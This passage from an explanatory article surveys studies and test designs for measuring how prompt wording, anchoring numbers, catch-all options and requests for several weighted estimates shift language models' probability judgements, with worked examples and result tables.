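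A follow-up with 300 tracts isolated the effect of the description. Some tracts consist of a single block group, so both names refer to the same land and residents. Three GPT models estimated a population 17% to 29% lower when the prompt called such an area a block group rather than a tract. This closely parallels the two wordings of the hottest-day question, but the models were estimating counts, so it is an inference that they would show the same effect in probabilities.

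### Bins, option counts and "other" categories

No one seems to have published a study that tested language models by replicating the fault-tree experiment or Fox and Rottenstreich's wording experiment. The closest studies of list length and catch-all options measured something else, and mostly used models that are now outdated.

*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) compared questions with five and eleven options. On school maths problems, the number of options made no statistically significant difference to the accuracy of GPT-4o and the Llama models. For the other models, accuracy was higher with five options in 4 of 12 comparisons. These results are weak evidence about partition dependence, because the probabilities can change a lot without changing which option is highest.

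In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), researchers altered exam questions so that "none of the above" was the correct option. The token probability of GPT-4o-mini's chosen answer fell by 0.03 on average and rose in only 3 of 57 subjects. The models' results also changed when the option was worded differently, for example as "Answer not found". Wang, Ma and Liu found in an ablation that a catch-all option improves calibration on open-ended questions. These results don't show whether models raise the catch-all's probability enough when someone shortens the list.

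A fault-tree test would show that with only two lists. Suppose the first list gives six causes of a flight delay plus "some other cause". The evidence supports 0.30 for three of the named causes together and 0.05 for the catch-all, and the even split again has a weight of 0.3. The model would give the three causes 0.34 together and the catch-all 0.08. After the tester deletes the three causes, the catch-all should receive 0.34 + 0.08 = 0.42, but the formula gives it 0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.32. The missing 0.10 would go to the three named causes still on the list.

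For a numerical quantity, the tester changes the bins. One prompt asks for the probabilities of a delay under two hours and a longer delay, and a second prompt divides the longer delays into three bins. The probabilities of those three bins should add up to the first prompt's answer for longer delays. With a weight of 0.3 on the even split, they would total 0.075 more, because longer delays now fill three of four bins instead of one of two. Fox and Clemen found this kind of bias in people, but it remains a prediction for language models.

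## Checking whether a number in the prompt pulls the answer

Prompts often contain numbers that could anchor the model's answer, such as a colleague's estimate, a betting market's price or last month's forecast. A tester can check for this by changing only the number, as Tversky and Kahneman did with their wheel of fortune.

### The test and the anchoring index

A full test uses five versions of one question, each in a fresh session. The first version has no number and is the baseline. The next two, one with a low number and one with a high number, describe the number as random. The last two use the same numbers but attribute them to a reliable source. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used this design on factual questions.

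For the late flight, a random version might read: "A random-number generator produced 80. Is the probability that weather was the main cause higher or lower than 80%? What is the probability?" The matching version would present 80% as the estimate of the airline's operations centre. The anchoring index measures how far the answer follows the number:

anchoring index = (answer with the high anchor − answer with the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

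It is 0 if the answer stays where it was and 1 if the answer moves as far as the anchor does. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment it was (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36. Here is a hypothetical result for the flight, where the model says 60% without any number:

| Source of the number | Answer after 20% | Answer after 80% | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-number generator | 56% | 62% | 6 / 60 = 0.10 |
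| Operations centre | 40% | 70% | 30 / 60 = 0.50 |

The index doesn't use the baseline, but the baseline shows how far each anchor moved the answer. In this example, the low random number moved it by four points and the high one by two. If both anchors had raised the answer, something else in the added text would probably be responsible.

Repeating each version reduces the noise in the index, which is the difference between two noisy answers divided by the difference between their anchors. If answers vary with a standard deviation of 3 points and the anchors are 60 points apart, an index based on one answer per version has a standard deviation of about 0.07, almost as large as the effect of the random number in the table. Averaging ten answers per version reduces it to about 0.02.

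### When following the number is reasonable

Suppose the model averages its own estimate with the number in the prompt:

answer = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × number.

Subtracting one answer from the other cancels the model's own estimate, so the index equals w, the weight the model gives to the number in the prompt. A random number should get zero weight, however uncertain the model's own estimate is, because the number has nothing to do with the flight. The right weight for the operations centre's estimate depends on how much information the centre has that the model lacks. It could be close to 1 for a model with no information about the flight and close to 0 for one that has the information in the incident report.

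A high index for a reliable source therefore doesn't prove bias. Jhang subtracts the index for the random number from the index for the reliable source and calls the result source selectivity, which is 0.40 in the example. It measures whether a model distinguishes between the sources, but not whether its answers are accurate. The "reliable" numbers in Jhang's experiment were all wrong (the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5), so a model that knew the answer was right to ignore them.

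Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, shows that an anchor's effect depends heavily on what the model knows. On general-knowledge questions, the median index for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, was exactly zero. On questions about invented quantities it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor. Bose points out that this may be rational, because the prompt offered no other information about the invented quantity. People tend to rely partly on an anchor and partly on what they know. Bose didn't include questions of intermediate difficulty, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the model would do the same.

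Jhang's 50 questions asked for real quantities, and for these the index uses logarithms, so that doubling an estimate counts the same whatever its size. If the true value is 1,000 and the anchors are 1,500 and 667, estimates of 1,100 and 950 give an index of ln(1,100/950) / ln(1,500/667) = 0.18. With numbers labelled as random, the average index was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and about 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b. For Qwen3-8B, a small model running with its reasoning switched off, it was 0.95, and this can't be excused as a sensible use of information. (Asking for five estimates instead of one lowered Qwen3-8B's index and raised that of gpt-oss-120b.)

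Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash because a trial round showed that they had memorized too many of the answers. A low anchoring index on memorized facts is weak evidence of how a model will treat a number in a forecasting question, where it has no answer to recall.

### SynAnchors

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of questions among these studies. Its dataset, SynAnchors, contains 100 questions. The researchers generated questions with the model DeepSeek-R1, then filtered them by hand to keep those whose answers the models did not seem to know. Sixty use the two-step procedure from psychology, in which the model first says whether, for example, the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, and then estimates the number. The other 40 put an unrelated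 number before the question, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican.

The researchers asked each of 11 models most questions 100 times per condition. They counted a two-step question as anchored if the high and low anchors produced significantly different answers and the index, calculated from medians, exceeded 0.4. Questions with an unrelated number had no high and low versions, so they counted as anchored if the answers differed significantly from those given without the number and the average change exceeded 20%. The table shows seven of the models.

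| Model | Average index, two-step | Anchored, two-step | Anchored, unrelated number | Anchored, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
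| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |

Human studies usually find an index of 0.4 to 0.6. All of these models are now old, and those without reasoning date from 2024, so their index levels are out of date, but the gap between the two kinds of question is still informative. A model might reasonably take "higher or lower than 2,500?" as a hint that the answer is somewhere near 2,500, because people seldom ask such a question about an absurd number. The model wasn't told that the number was random, so some of the two-step effect may be sensible inference. A number from a slot machine is plainly random and gives no such hint, and on that question the larger models did much better than the small ones.

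Two features of the scoring may inflate the effects. The researchers used the absolute value of the index, so an answer that moved away from the anchor counted as much as one that moved towards it. The average change after an unrelated number also includes the ordinary variation between two answers to the same question.

Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces anchoring. The two reasoning models have the lowest totals, but they are also far larger than most of the others. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, comes within six percentage points of both, and it did slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 on the questions with an unrelated number. The researchers also read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and found more mentions of the anchor on questions where the model was anchored. They take this as a sign that other information dilutes the anchor when the model reasons. The model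 could also use the anchor more when it has little other information.

They then tried six remedies on two small models. The table shows the share of all questions that were anchored.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Telling the model to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Adding background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Giving the model a second turn to improve its answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
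| Fine-tuning on answers given without an anchor | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of early and final layers | 37.5% to 38.5% | 38.0% to 40.0% |
| Having the model set its own standard before answering | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Each question accounts for about one percentage point, so most of the improvements reflect a change in only two or three questions. Only the last remedy produced a clear improvement, and only for Llama. For Qwen, it reduced anchoring from 43.3% to 34.5% on the two-step questions but raised it from 35.0% to 50.0% on the questions with an unrelated number.

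### How an anchor changes the probabilities behind an answer

Looking only at the answer a model writes can miss part of an anchor's effect. Suppose a model gives "40%" a token probability of 0.3, "50%" a probability of 0.5 and "60%" a probability of 0.2. If a high anchor lowers the probability of "40%" to 0.2 and raises that of "60%" to 0.3, "50%" remains the most likely answer, but the probability-weighted average rises from 49% to 51%.

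In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) measured this average in six small models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. The prompts followed the wheel-of-fortune experiment, with new questions such as one about the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations. For each prompt, the method computes the probability of every answer from "0%" to "100%", divides these 101 probabilities by their total, and averages the answers, weighted by probability.

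With anchors of 10 and 65, the high anchor raised the average answer by a median of 7.17 percentage points across the models. Dividing this shift by the 55-point gap between the anchors gives an index of 0.13, compared with 0.36 for the people in the original experiment, although they answered only one question. Most of the shifts stayed positive with other pairs of anchors 55 points apart, such as 20 and 75. Llama-2-7B had some of the largest shifts, but its answers sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the anchors.

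Valencia-Clavijo also calculated how much the anchor contributes to the probability of each answer. The prompt has four parts, and the contribution is the average change in the answer's log-probability when the anchor is added to each of the eight combinations of the other three. In GPT-Neo-125M, the high anchor usually raised the average answer but contributed less than the low anchor. These results are compatible because the contributions are averaged over all 101 answers. The average measures whether an anchor makes percentages in general more likely, which can happen without the answers moving towards the anchor.

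The method requires access to the probabilities a model assigns to whole answers, which many paid services do not provide. All six models are also older and much weaker than the ones people use now, so the sizes of the shifts may not hold for current models.

### Why stronger models can look more anchored

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024, published in a journal in 2026), Lou and Sun were less hopeful than Huang and colleagues. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 62 questions with hints, and the stronger models consistently followed the hints. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the hint solved the problem, but showing a model both the high and the low hint helped.

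But Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, found that in price negotiations between models, reasoning models were less prone to anchoring. Three differences between the studies probably explain most of the disagreement.

The first is the kind of number. Lou and Sun's hints were facts and expert opinions, which a capable model has some reason to use. A stronger model may follow them more consistently because it better understands that they are relevant. A number from Huang and colleagues' slot machine gives a model no such reason, and stronger models were anchored less by it.

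The models also differ. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are stronger than GPT-3.5 but are not reasoning models, and prompting a model to reason isn't the same as training it to reason. Lou and Sun's results therefore don't contradict a finding about DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3.

Finally, the models may differ in how much knowledge they have about the questions. A model with the relevant knowledge can answer without a hint, and larger models have more knowledge, so a study can mistake the benefit of knowledge for a benefit of reasoning. Jhang's results don't separate the two either, because Qwen3-8B, which followed random numbers almost completely, was both small and not reasoning.

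Evidence about judge models, which rate the work of other models, fits the first explanation. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), prompts that included information about an earlier score lowered the ratings of seven out of eight models. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. GPT-4.1 had one of the largest shifts, 0.67 standard deviations. Including an earlier score defeats the purpose of asking for an independent rating, even though the score looks relevant. The study also measured the effect of presenting the task as a revision without the full information about the score. A tester who pastes an old forecast into a prompt needs the same control, because the word "revise" may itself affect the answer.

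A fair comparison would give weak and strong models, with and without reasoning, the same numbers from relevant and irrelevant sources. AnchorBench, a benchmark that Borjigin and colleagues presented in 2026, moves toward such a comparison. According to Jhang, it separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones for several of the ways an anchor can enter a prompt.

### Warnings against anchoring

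The easiest remedy would be to warn the model. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, included such a warning among 38 prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. These models are outdated, but they had to make real forecasts, answering 100 yes-or-no questions about events at the end of 2024, after their training data ended.

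The warning changed the Brier score by only 0.001 compared with a plain request for a probability. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227. However, the warning brought the forecasts to an average of 11.9 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the plain request, and closer than any other prompt did. It thus seems to have made the forecasts more cautious but not more accurate.

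The researchers did not plant any anchors in the questions, so a warning may have had little to correct. The study shows that a warning is not worth adding to every forecast, but it does not show that a warning would fail against a misleading number. A prompt that told models to start from the historical frequency of similar events, which amounts to choosing a useful anchor, improved the score by 0.011. After correction for the number of prompts tested, that improvement could be due to chance.

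Telling gpt-oss-120B that it was taking part in a study on anchoring bias did not reduce the effect of anchors either. Bose did this in half of the trials. On invented quantities, the median anchoring index was 1.01 with this information and 0.95 without it.

It is safer to keep the number out of the prompt. A user who knows that the market price is 80% can ask the model without mentioning it, get 60%, and then decide how much weight to give the price. With equal weights, the result is 70%. This is the same average as in the formula above, except that the user chooses w. If the prompt has to include a number, Lou and Sun's remedy of showing two hints is a fallback. But if the model gives both hints some weight, they pull its answer towards their midpoint, which helps only if the truth lies near there.

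### Quantities and probabilities

Almost all of this evidence concerns quantities, such as fjords, kilograms and populations. Answers in percent are not enough to make a test relevant to stated confidence, because a percentage can be a quantity too. The share of United Nations members that are in Asia is a fact anyone can look up, whereas the probability that weather delayed a flight expresses how uncertain someone is. Valencia-Clavijo's answers run from 0% to 100% but are estimates of quantities. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) likewise has models estimate a variable on an 11-point percentage scale.

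The closest test with random anchors and probability answers is a small pilot by Jhang. Each condition had four problems, which gave the shares of two groups in a population and a success rate for each, and asked for the overall rate. When GPT-4o-mini gave several estimates on a scale from 0 to 100, its answer was 3.3 percentage points higher with the high anchor than with the low one. On a scale from 0 to 13, the difference was 0.9 points. Four problems are far too few to establish either number. The probabilities also follow from arithmetic, so the pilot doesn't cover cases where a model has to judge uncertain evidence.

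Jhang's larger experiments suggest another way that numbers in a prompt can affect a probability. Four models read short problems that gave a base rate and the accuracy of a piece of evidence, and had to work out the resulting probability. On the scale from 0 to 100, 40 of 128 replies contained an estimate that matched a percentage in the problem. A match may be a coincidence, and these percentages are relevant evidence, but a base rate is seldom the right answer once there is new evidence. Scales from 0 to 13 and from 0 to 15 almost eliminated the matches but raised the average error by about 7 percentage points, so an unusual scale can make anchoring look smaller even when the answers are worse.

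For now, anyone who needs to know whether a number pulls a model's probabilities has to run the test on their own questions. The questions should include events to which the model gives high, low and middling probabilities, because an answer can't move below 0% or above 100%. An answer of 97% can rise by at most three percentage points, so its index for a high anchor is bound to look small.

### Whether the first entry of a list anchors the later ones

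Nafar and colleagues suggest that a poor first number can distort the rest of a distribution. This would apply to a top-k list too. In the advertising question, the 0.95 for the first guess might have raised the second to 0.35, but the model might equally have assigned each probability independently.

No study seems to have isolated this effect. Jhang compared the probabilities that models gave for three mutually exclusive options in one reply with those they gave in a separate call for each option. After normalization, the average error was 7.4 percentage points for the single reply and 7.0 for the separate calls, a difference that could be due to chance. If the first probability in a reply does distort the others, the loss of accuracy was too small to detect here.

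In another of Jhang's experiments, four models gave five estimates of the same probability, and some prompts made them commit to a single best estimate first. Committing first changed the average error by only 0.2 points, with an interval from 1.6 points lower to 1.4 points higher. The experiment measured accuracy, so this result doesn't show whether the later estimates stayed close to the first. The five estimates were also alternative values for one probability rather than probabilities of different answers. Jhang hypothesizes that the first entry anchors the rest but doesn't test this.

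Order matters in some tasks. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped the positions of two documents on a page of search results, one supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. The swap affected nine models by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. In a passive version of the task, the effect was undetectable in nine of ten models. This suggests that the order mostly influenced which documents the models chose to open, a choice that doesn't arise when a model writes the list itself.

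A direct test would fix the first entry by starting the model's reply with "weather: 0.60" in one version and "weather: 0.90" in the other, then letting the model add the second most likely cause. If only one cause can be right, the second probability can be at most 0.40 in the first version and 0.10 in the second, so a coherent model should lower it or leave it unchanged, while anchoring would raise it. If it rises from 0.15 to 0.30, the index is 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5, and the second list is also incoherent because it adds up to 1.20. An index near zero would be harder to interpret, because a pull towards the first number and a reduction to keep the total from exceeding one could cancel out.

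## Asking for several estimates of the same quantity

A user can ask a model for several estimates of one probability, with a weight for each, and combine them into a single number. This format, called multi-estimate elicitation, is meant to make the model consider several values, so that its answers are less extreme and it is harder to mislead. Jhang's anchoring experiment was part of a large test of this idea, and an earlier study by the same researcher measured how the format changes a model's response to new evidence. Asking for five estimates made answers less extreme, but it often weakened the response to good evidence and did not reliably remove biases.

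### Five estimates and their weights

In one recorded example, GPT-6.1 Sol read that Tomasz hikes nearly every weekend and writes down every bird species he sees. When asked for one probability that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club, it answered 2%. In a separate call, Jhang asked it for five estimates of that probability and a weight for how likely each estimate was, with the weights summing to 1.

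| Estimate | Weight | Estimate × weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.15 | 0.075% |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.300% |
| 2% | 0.30 | 0.600% |
| 3% | 0.15 | 0.450% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.500% |
| Weighted mean | 1.00 | 1.925% |

The estimates are alternative values for the same probability, so they need not sum to one, unlike the probabilities in a distribution over answers. If each weight is the probability that its estimate is correct, then the weighted mean of the estimates is the probability of the statement, by the law of total probability. A coherent model should therefore give about the same number whether it is asked for one estimate or for several with weights, as GPT-6.1 Sol did here.

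The same reply can produce other numbers. The unweighted average is 2.3%, and the two estimates with the highest weight, 1% and 2%, average 1.5%. The weighted standard deviation, a measure of how far apart the estimates are, is 1.3 percentage points. A user should choose which number to use before seeing the answers, since different numbers can lead to different conclusions.

### Why one reply is not five samples

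A model writes the five estimates in sequence, and each one depends on those before it. If σ is the standard deviation of one estimate and ρ the correlation between any two, the average of five has a standard deviation of

σ × √((1 + 4ρ) / 5).

If each estimate has a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of five independent estimates has a standard deviation of 4.5 points. If the correlation between each pair of estimates is 0.8, the figure is still 9.2 points. Averaging also cannot remove an error that all five estimates share.

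Psychologists have found that the average of two estimates from one person can be more accurate than a single estimate. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, points out that people in those experiments gave their two estimates at different times, which makes the estimates more independent than numbers a language model gives in one reply.

The same study asked models some questions twice. Two direct answers from Qwen3-8B differed by 9.6 points on average, and two weighted means differed by 7.7. Averaging five independent estimates, each as noisy as a direct answer, would have reduced the difference to about 4.3. For OLMo-2-7B, an open model from 2024, the difference rose from 7.7 points with direct answers to 9.5 with weighted means. Asking in separate sessions is a better way to average out a model's noise.

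### Answers at the ends of the scale

One reason to ask for several estimates is that models tend to give extreme answers. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) documented this tendency in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, using ProbCOPA, a set of 210 everyday inferences. For example, given that a drought occurred in a region, how likely is it that the crops perished as a result? Between 25 and 30 people rated each inference on a scale from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered each one 30 times.

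People's ratings covered the whole scale, clustering near the bottom, the middle and the top, with many in between. The models rarely gave middling values, although GPT-5 gave them more often than the others. The models' typical answers matched people's when people found an inference very likely or very unlikely, but diverged when people were unsure. A model's repeated answers almost always varied less than the ratings of different people, and Gemini 3's varied less on all 210 items.

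People's average ratings are stable across groups. When a new group rated 30 of the items, its averages had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the first group's. But the ratings aren't the true probabilities, so a model that answers 90% where people average 50% is not necessarily wrong. People did not closely agree on a middling value for any item, so an average of 50% usually reflects a range of opinions.

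In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang measured how often answers were at most 5% or at least 95%, and how far new evidence changed them. Each item gave a photograph's caption and a statement about the scene. A further sentence, written by a person, made the statement more or less likely. In Jhang's example, someone infers rain from wet ground and umbrellas, then learns of a water-splashing festival nearby. The model gave its probability with and without the further sentence in separate calls.

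Fifteen configurations (models with particular settings) each answered 120 or 240 items. In the table, movement is the average change, in percentage points, in the direction the evidence supports.

| Configuration | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 |
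| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 38.8% | 22.5% | 26.6 | 24.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 32.3% | 23.3% | 28.3 | 24.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.4% | 4.2% | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |

Extreme answers became less common in all 15 configurations, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. This can help when a user plans to update a forecast, because a model that starts at 100% cannot raise its answer when supporting evidence arrives.

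### A weaker response to evidence

In 14 of the 15 configurations, the weighted mean also moved less than the direct answer did, by 2.3 to 13.7 points. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose weighted mean moved 0.5 points more, a difference that could be due to chance.

Pulling every answer towards 50% would produce both effects. To match Qwen3-8B's loss of movement, this adjustment would have to turn a direct answer of 100% into about 79%. A user could make that adjustment to the direct answers without asking for five estimates.

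But such a pull never reverses the direction of a change, and reversals became more common with five estimates. After a sentence that should have raised the probability, Qwen3-8B's direct answer stayed exactly the same in 22.9% of cases and fell in 14%. With five estimates, it stayed the same in only 4.6% of cases but fell in 34%. Jhang suggests that direct answers often stay on the same round number before and after the evidence. Asking for five estimates moves the answer off that number, but in a small model it often moves in the wrong direction.

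How far the answer moves also depends on how the several estimates are reduced to one number. For gpt-oss-120b, the plain average moved 5.9 points less than the direct answer, the weighted mean moved 2.3 points less, and the estimate with the highest weight moved 1.7 points more. The plain average moved least and the highest-weighted estimate moved most in 14 of the 15 configurations. Jhang made this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it needs a new test.

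Different summaries of the same estimates can move in opposite directions. In one item, about an older woman using a computer, the new sentence placed her at a counter in an Apple store. The highest-weighted estimate of Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, fell from 75% to 15%, and its weighted mean fell from 49.6% to 32.5%. But its plain average rose from 20% to 37%, because less likely interpretations of the scene counted as much as the main one.

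OLMo-2-7B did not follow this order. All three of its readings lost 13 to 15 points. Weights can improve an answer only if they reflect which estimates the model favours, and fewer than a third of OLMo-2-7B's replies had weights that summed to roughly one.

A smaller movement isn't necessarily worse, since nobody knows how far each sentence should have moved the probability. Asking for five estimates might correct an overreaction, or it might weaken every response, including justified ones. To tell which is happening, a tester needs both information that should change the answer and information that shouldn't.

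### Five biases under both formats

Jhang's larger study has both kinds. It covers six of the configurations in the table, all except OLMo-2-7B. Jhang published the hypotheses and the analysis plan on October 22, 2026, before collecting the main data. Jhang asked each question twice, once for a single estimate and once for five, using a separate call each time.

There were 20 possible tests for each configuration. A trial round removed tests that could reveal little, for example because a model already answered almost perfectly, leaving 45. None involved Qwen3-8B, whose results are only descriptive. Eleven of the 45 tests showed a reliable effect. A twelfth failed when Jhang replaced one missing answer with the value least favourable to the hypothesis.

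Six of the 11 results concern only single estimates. Of the 21 tests that compared one estimate with five, only five found a reliable difference, all in the experiment on hindsight. Three favoured asking for five estimates and two favoured asking for one. The other 16 tests do not prove that the formats are equivalent, particularly with only 20 to 90 items per test.

With random numbers as anchors, Qwen3-8B's anchoring index fell from 0.95 when it was asked for one estimate to 0.34 when it was asked for five, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. Neither change is reliable. The 95% interval for Qwen3-8B's change runs from −1.99 to 0.77, and the interval for its one-estimate index runs from about −0.2 to 2.2. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the only configuration with a formal test of the difference, had an index near zero in both formats.

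**Hindsight.** People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Jhang tested a model for this with 90 situations from ProbCOPA, each with two possible results. The model first made a forecast. In other calls, Jhang told it that one of the results had happened and asked it to ignore this and make its estimate from the situation alone.

When asked for a single estimate, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both Gemini configurations gave answers 2 to 4 points below their original forecasts, the opposite of human hindsight bias. Asking for five estimates changed Claude's shift from −3.2 points to −1.4, and that of Gemini with high reasoning from −4.0 to 0.5. But it moved gpt-oss-120b's shift from zero to 6 points in the direction of human hindsight bias. The instruction to set the result aside had a much larger effect on some models, lowering the single estimates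 of GPT-6.1 Sol, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B by about 50 points.

Jhang also told the models that a result had happened and then asked how likely it was. The answer should be 100%, and the next table shows how far below 100% the models' answers were on average.

**Base rates.** People often neglect how common a condition is when they interpret a test for it. If 10% of cases have the condition, and the test detects 90% of them but also gives a positive result for 10% of the others, a positive result means a 50% chance of having it. When asked for a single estimate, all six configurations were within 0.03 points of the correct answers on average, so asking for more estimates could barely improve accuracy. When asked for five, Claude's average error rose to 1.0 point and Qwen3-8B's to 0.7. GPT-6.1 Sol put all the weight on one value every time and stayed accurate.

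**Conjunctions.** A person cannot be more likely to be a truck driver who belongs to a birdwatching club than to be a truck driver. When Jhang asked about the two statements in separate calls and requested one estimate for each, gpt-oss-120b rated the combination an average of 10 points more likely than the single statement, and Qwen3-8B rated it 13 points more likely. With five estimates the gaps were 7 and 8 points, but the reductions could be due to chance. Asking about the related statements in one prompt worked better, with the combination rated less likely than the single statement on average in every configuration.

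**Defaults and advice.** Jhang asked which of two options was better for someone and labelled one of them, chosen at random, as the current choice or the preselected default. No test found a reliable effect of these labels in either format. In a third version, an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended one option. This advice should affect the ratings, and the table shows how many points higher the models rated an option when the adviser recommended it rather than the other option.

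| Configuration | Error after learning the result, one estimate | Error after learning the result, five estimates | Effect of advice, one estimate | Effect of advice, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0 | 0.9 | 49.8 | 50.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.9 | 20.7 | 53.0 | 49.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 6.2 | 8.7 | 65.7 | 59.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 24.3 | 25.7 | 71.9 | 58.4 |
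| gpt-oss-120b | 7.2 | 17.9 | 50.3 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.0 | 25.1 | 64.0 | 36.0 |

Of the 11 confirmed effects, only the increase in gpt-oss-120b's error after it was given the result clearly exceeded the 5-point threshold that Jhang had set in advance for an effect worth caring about. This is partly because estimates can only be too low when the right answer is 100%, so any spread lowers the average.

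The results for advice fit the idea that asking for five estimates weakens responses to information in general, at least in the smaller models. Qwen3-8B's response to advice fell by 44%, and its response to evidence fell by 43% in the earlier study. If the format filtered out only irrelevant information, neither should have fallen so much.

### The cost of asking for weights

Asking a model for weights might change the estimates it writes. In a second preregistered experiment, Jhang tested this separately from the effect of using the weights in the average. The experiment used four models: Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 Super and Spark X2.6.

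Some problems required the same kind of calculation as the base-rate questions. Others gave rates for two groups and asked for the overall success rate. If 60% of people are in a group with a success rate of 50% and the rest are in a group with a rate of 40%, the overall success rate is 46%, even if the problem instead gives the failure rates of 50% and 60%. The last column shows the difference between the answers to these two versions. All figures are in percentage points.

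| Prompt | Error, base rates | Error, two groups | Gap between success and failure versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| One estimate after working out the arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates, no weights | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights raised the three measures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. Once the model had written weighted estimates, averaging them with or without the weights changed the measures by less than 0.1 points. The harm therefore arose because the request changed the estimates themselves. Comparing only the weighted and plain averages of the same replies would not reveal it.

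Asking for several estimates seems to help with the two-group problems, but the advantage of the weighted version came entirely from Gemma, whose error fell by 31.5 points. For the other three models, the weighted version's error was on average 2.8 points higher than a single estimate's. Working out the arithmetic first was the best method on all three measures.

Weights mattered more in stronger models. In the trial round of the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5's average error on base rates was 0.9 points with its weights and 5.9 without them. GPT-6.1 Sol's was almost zero with weights and 1.5 without. If a capable model puts nearly all the weight on the right value, a plain average ignores that information.

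*Hearsay or Fact?* makes a similar comparison with two older small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. When Jhang stopped asking for weights, GPT-4o-mini moved an average of 18.7 points in response to evidence, up from 13.2. When asked for a single estimate, it moved 21.6 points on average. GPT-4.1-mini showed the same pattern. But the spread among the estimates also fell by more than half, so the models were partly returning to a single answer.

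Some models do not give all five estimates requested. In an exploratory test, Nemotron gave only one line in 55 of 70 replies. Asking it for a best estimate first and then five values in ascending order reduced this to 5 of 70. In a later preregistered test, however, neither change reliably improved accuracy across the models.

### Three options, together or separately

Jhang used the same four models to compare asking for the probabilities of three options in one reply with asking for them in separate calls. Exactly one of the options had to be true. The comparison also included a prompt that told the model to make the probabilities total 100%. Jhang normalized all the answers before scoring them.

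| Method | Average total before normalizing | Average error, in points | Most likely option identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply, told to make the total 100% | 102.6% | 8.7 | 77.7% |
| One reply, no rule about the total | 101.1% | 7.4 | 81.6% |
| A separate call for each option | 100.3% | 7.0 | 80.1% |

Dropping the rule about the total reduced the error by 1.3 points. None of the differences in the last column was reliable. Separate calls brought no reliable gain over a single reply without the rule, so a user of these models can save two calls by asking about all three options at once and normalizing the answers afterwards.

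This result seems to conflict with Wang, Ma and Liu's finding that a distribution was much better calibrated with the sum-to-one rule than without it. But their worst results came from unnormalized numbers, whereas Jhang normalized every set, and Jhang's totals were close to 100% even before normalization. Jhang's experiment covered only 16 problems per model, and the gain of 1.3 points is barely distinguishable from zero after correction for the number of tests, so it is a weak reason to drop the rule elsewhere.

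### When several estimates are worth asking for

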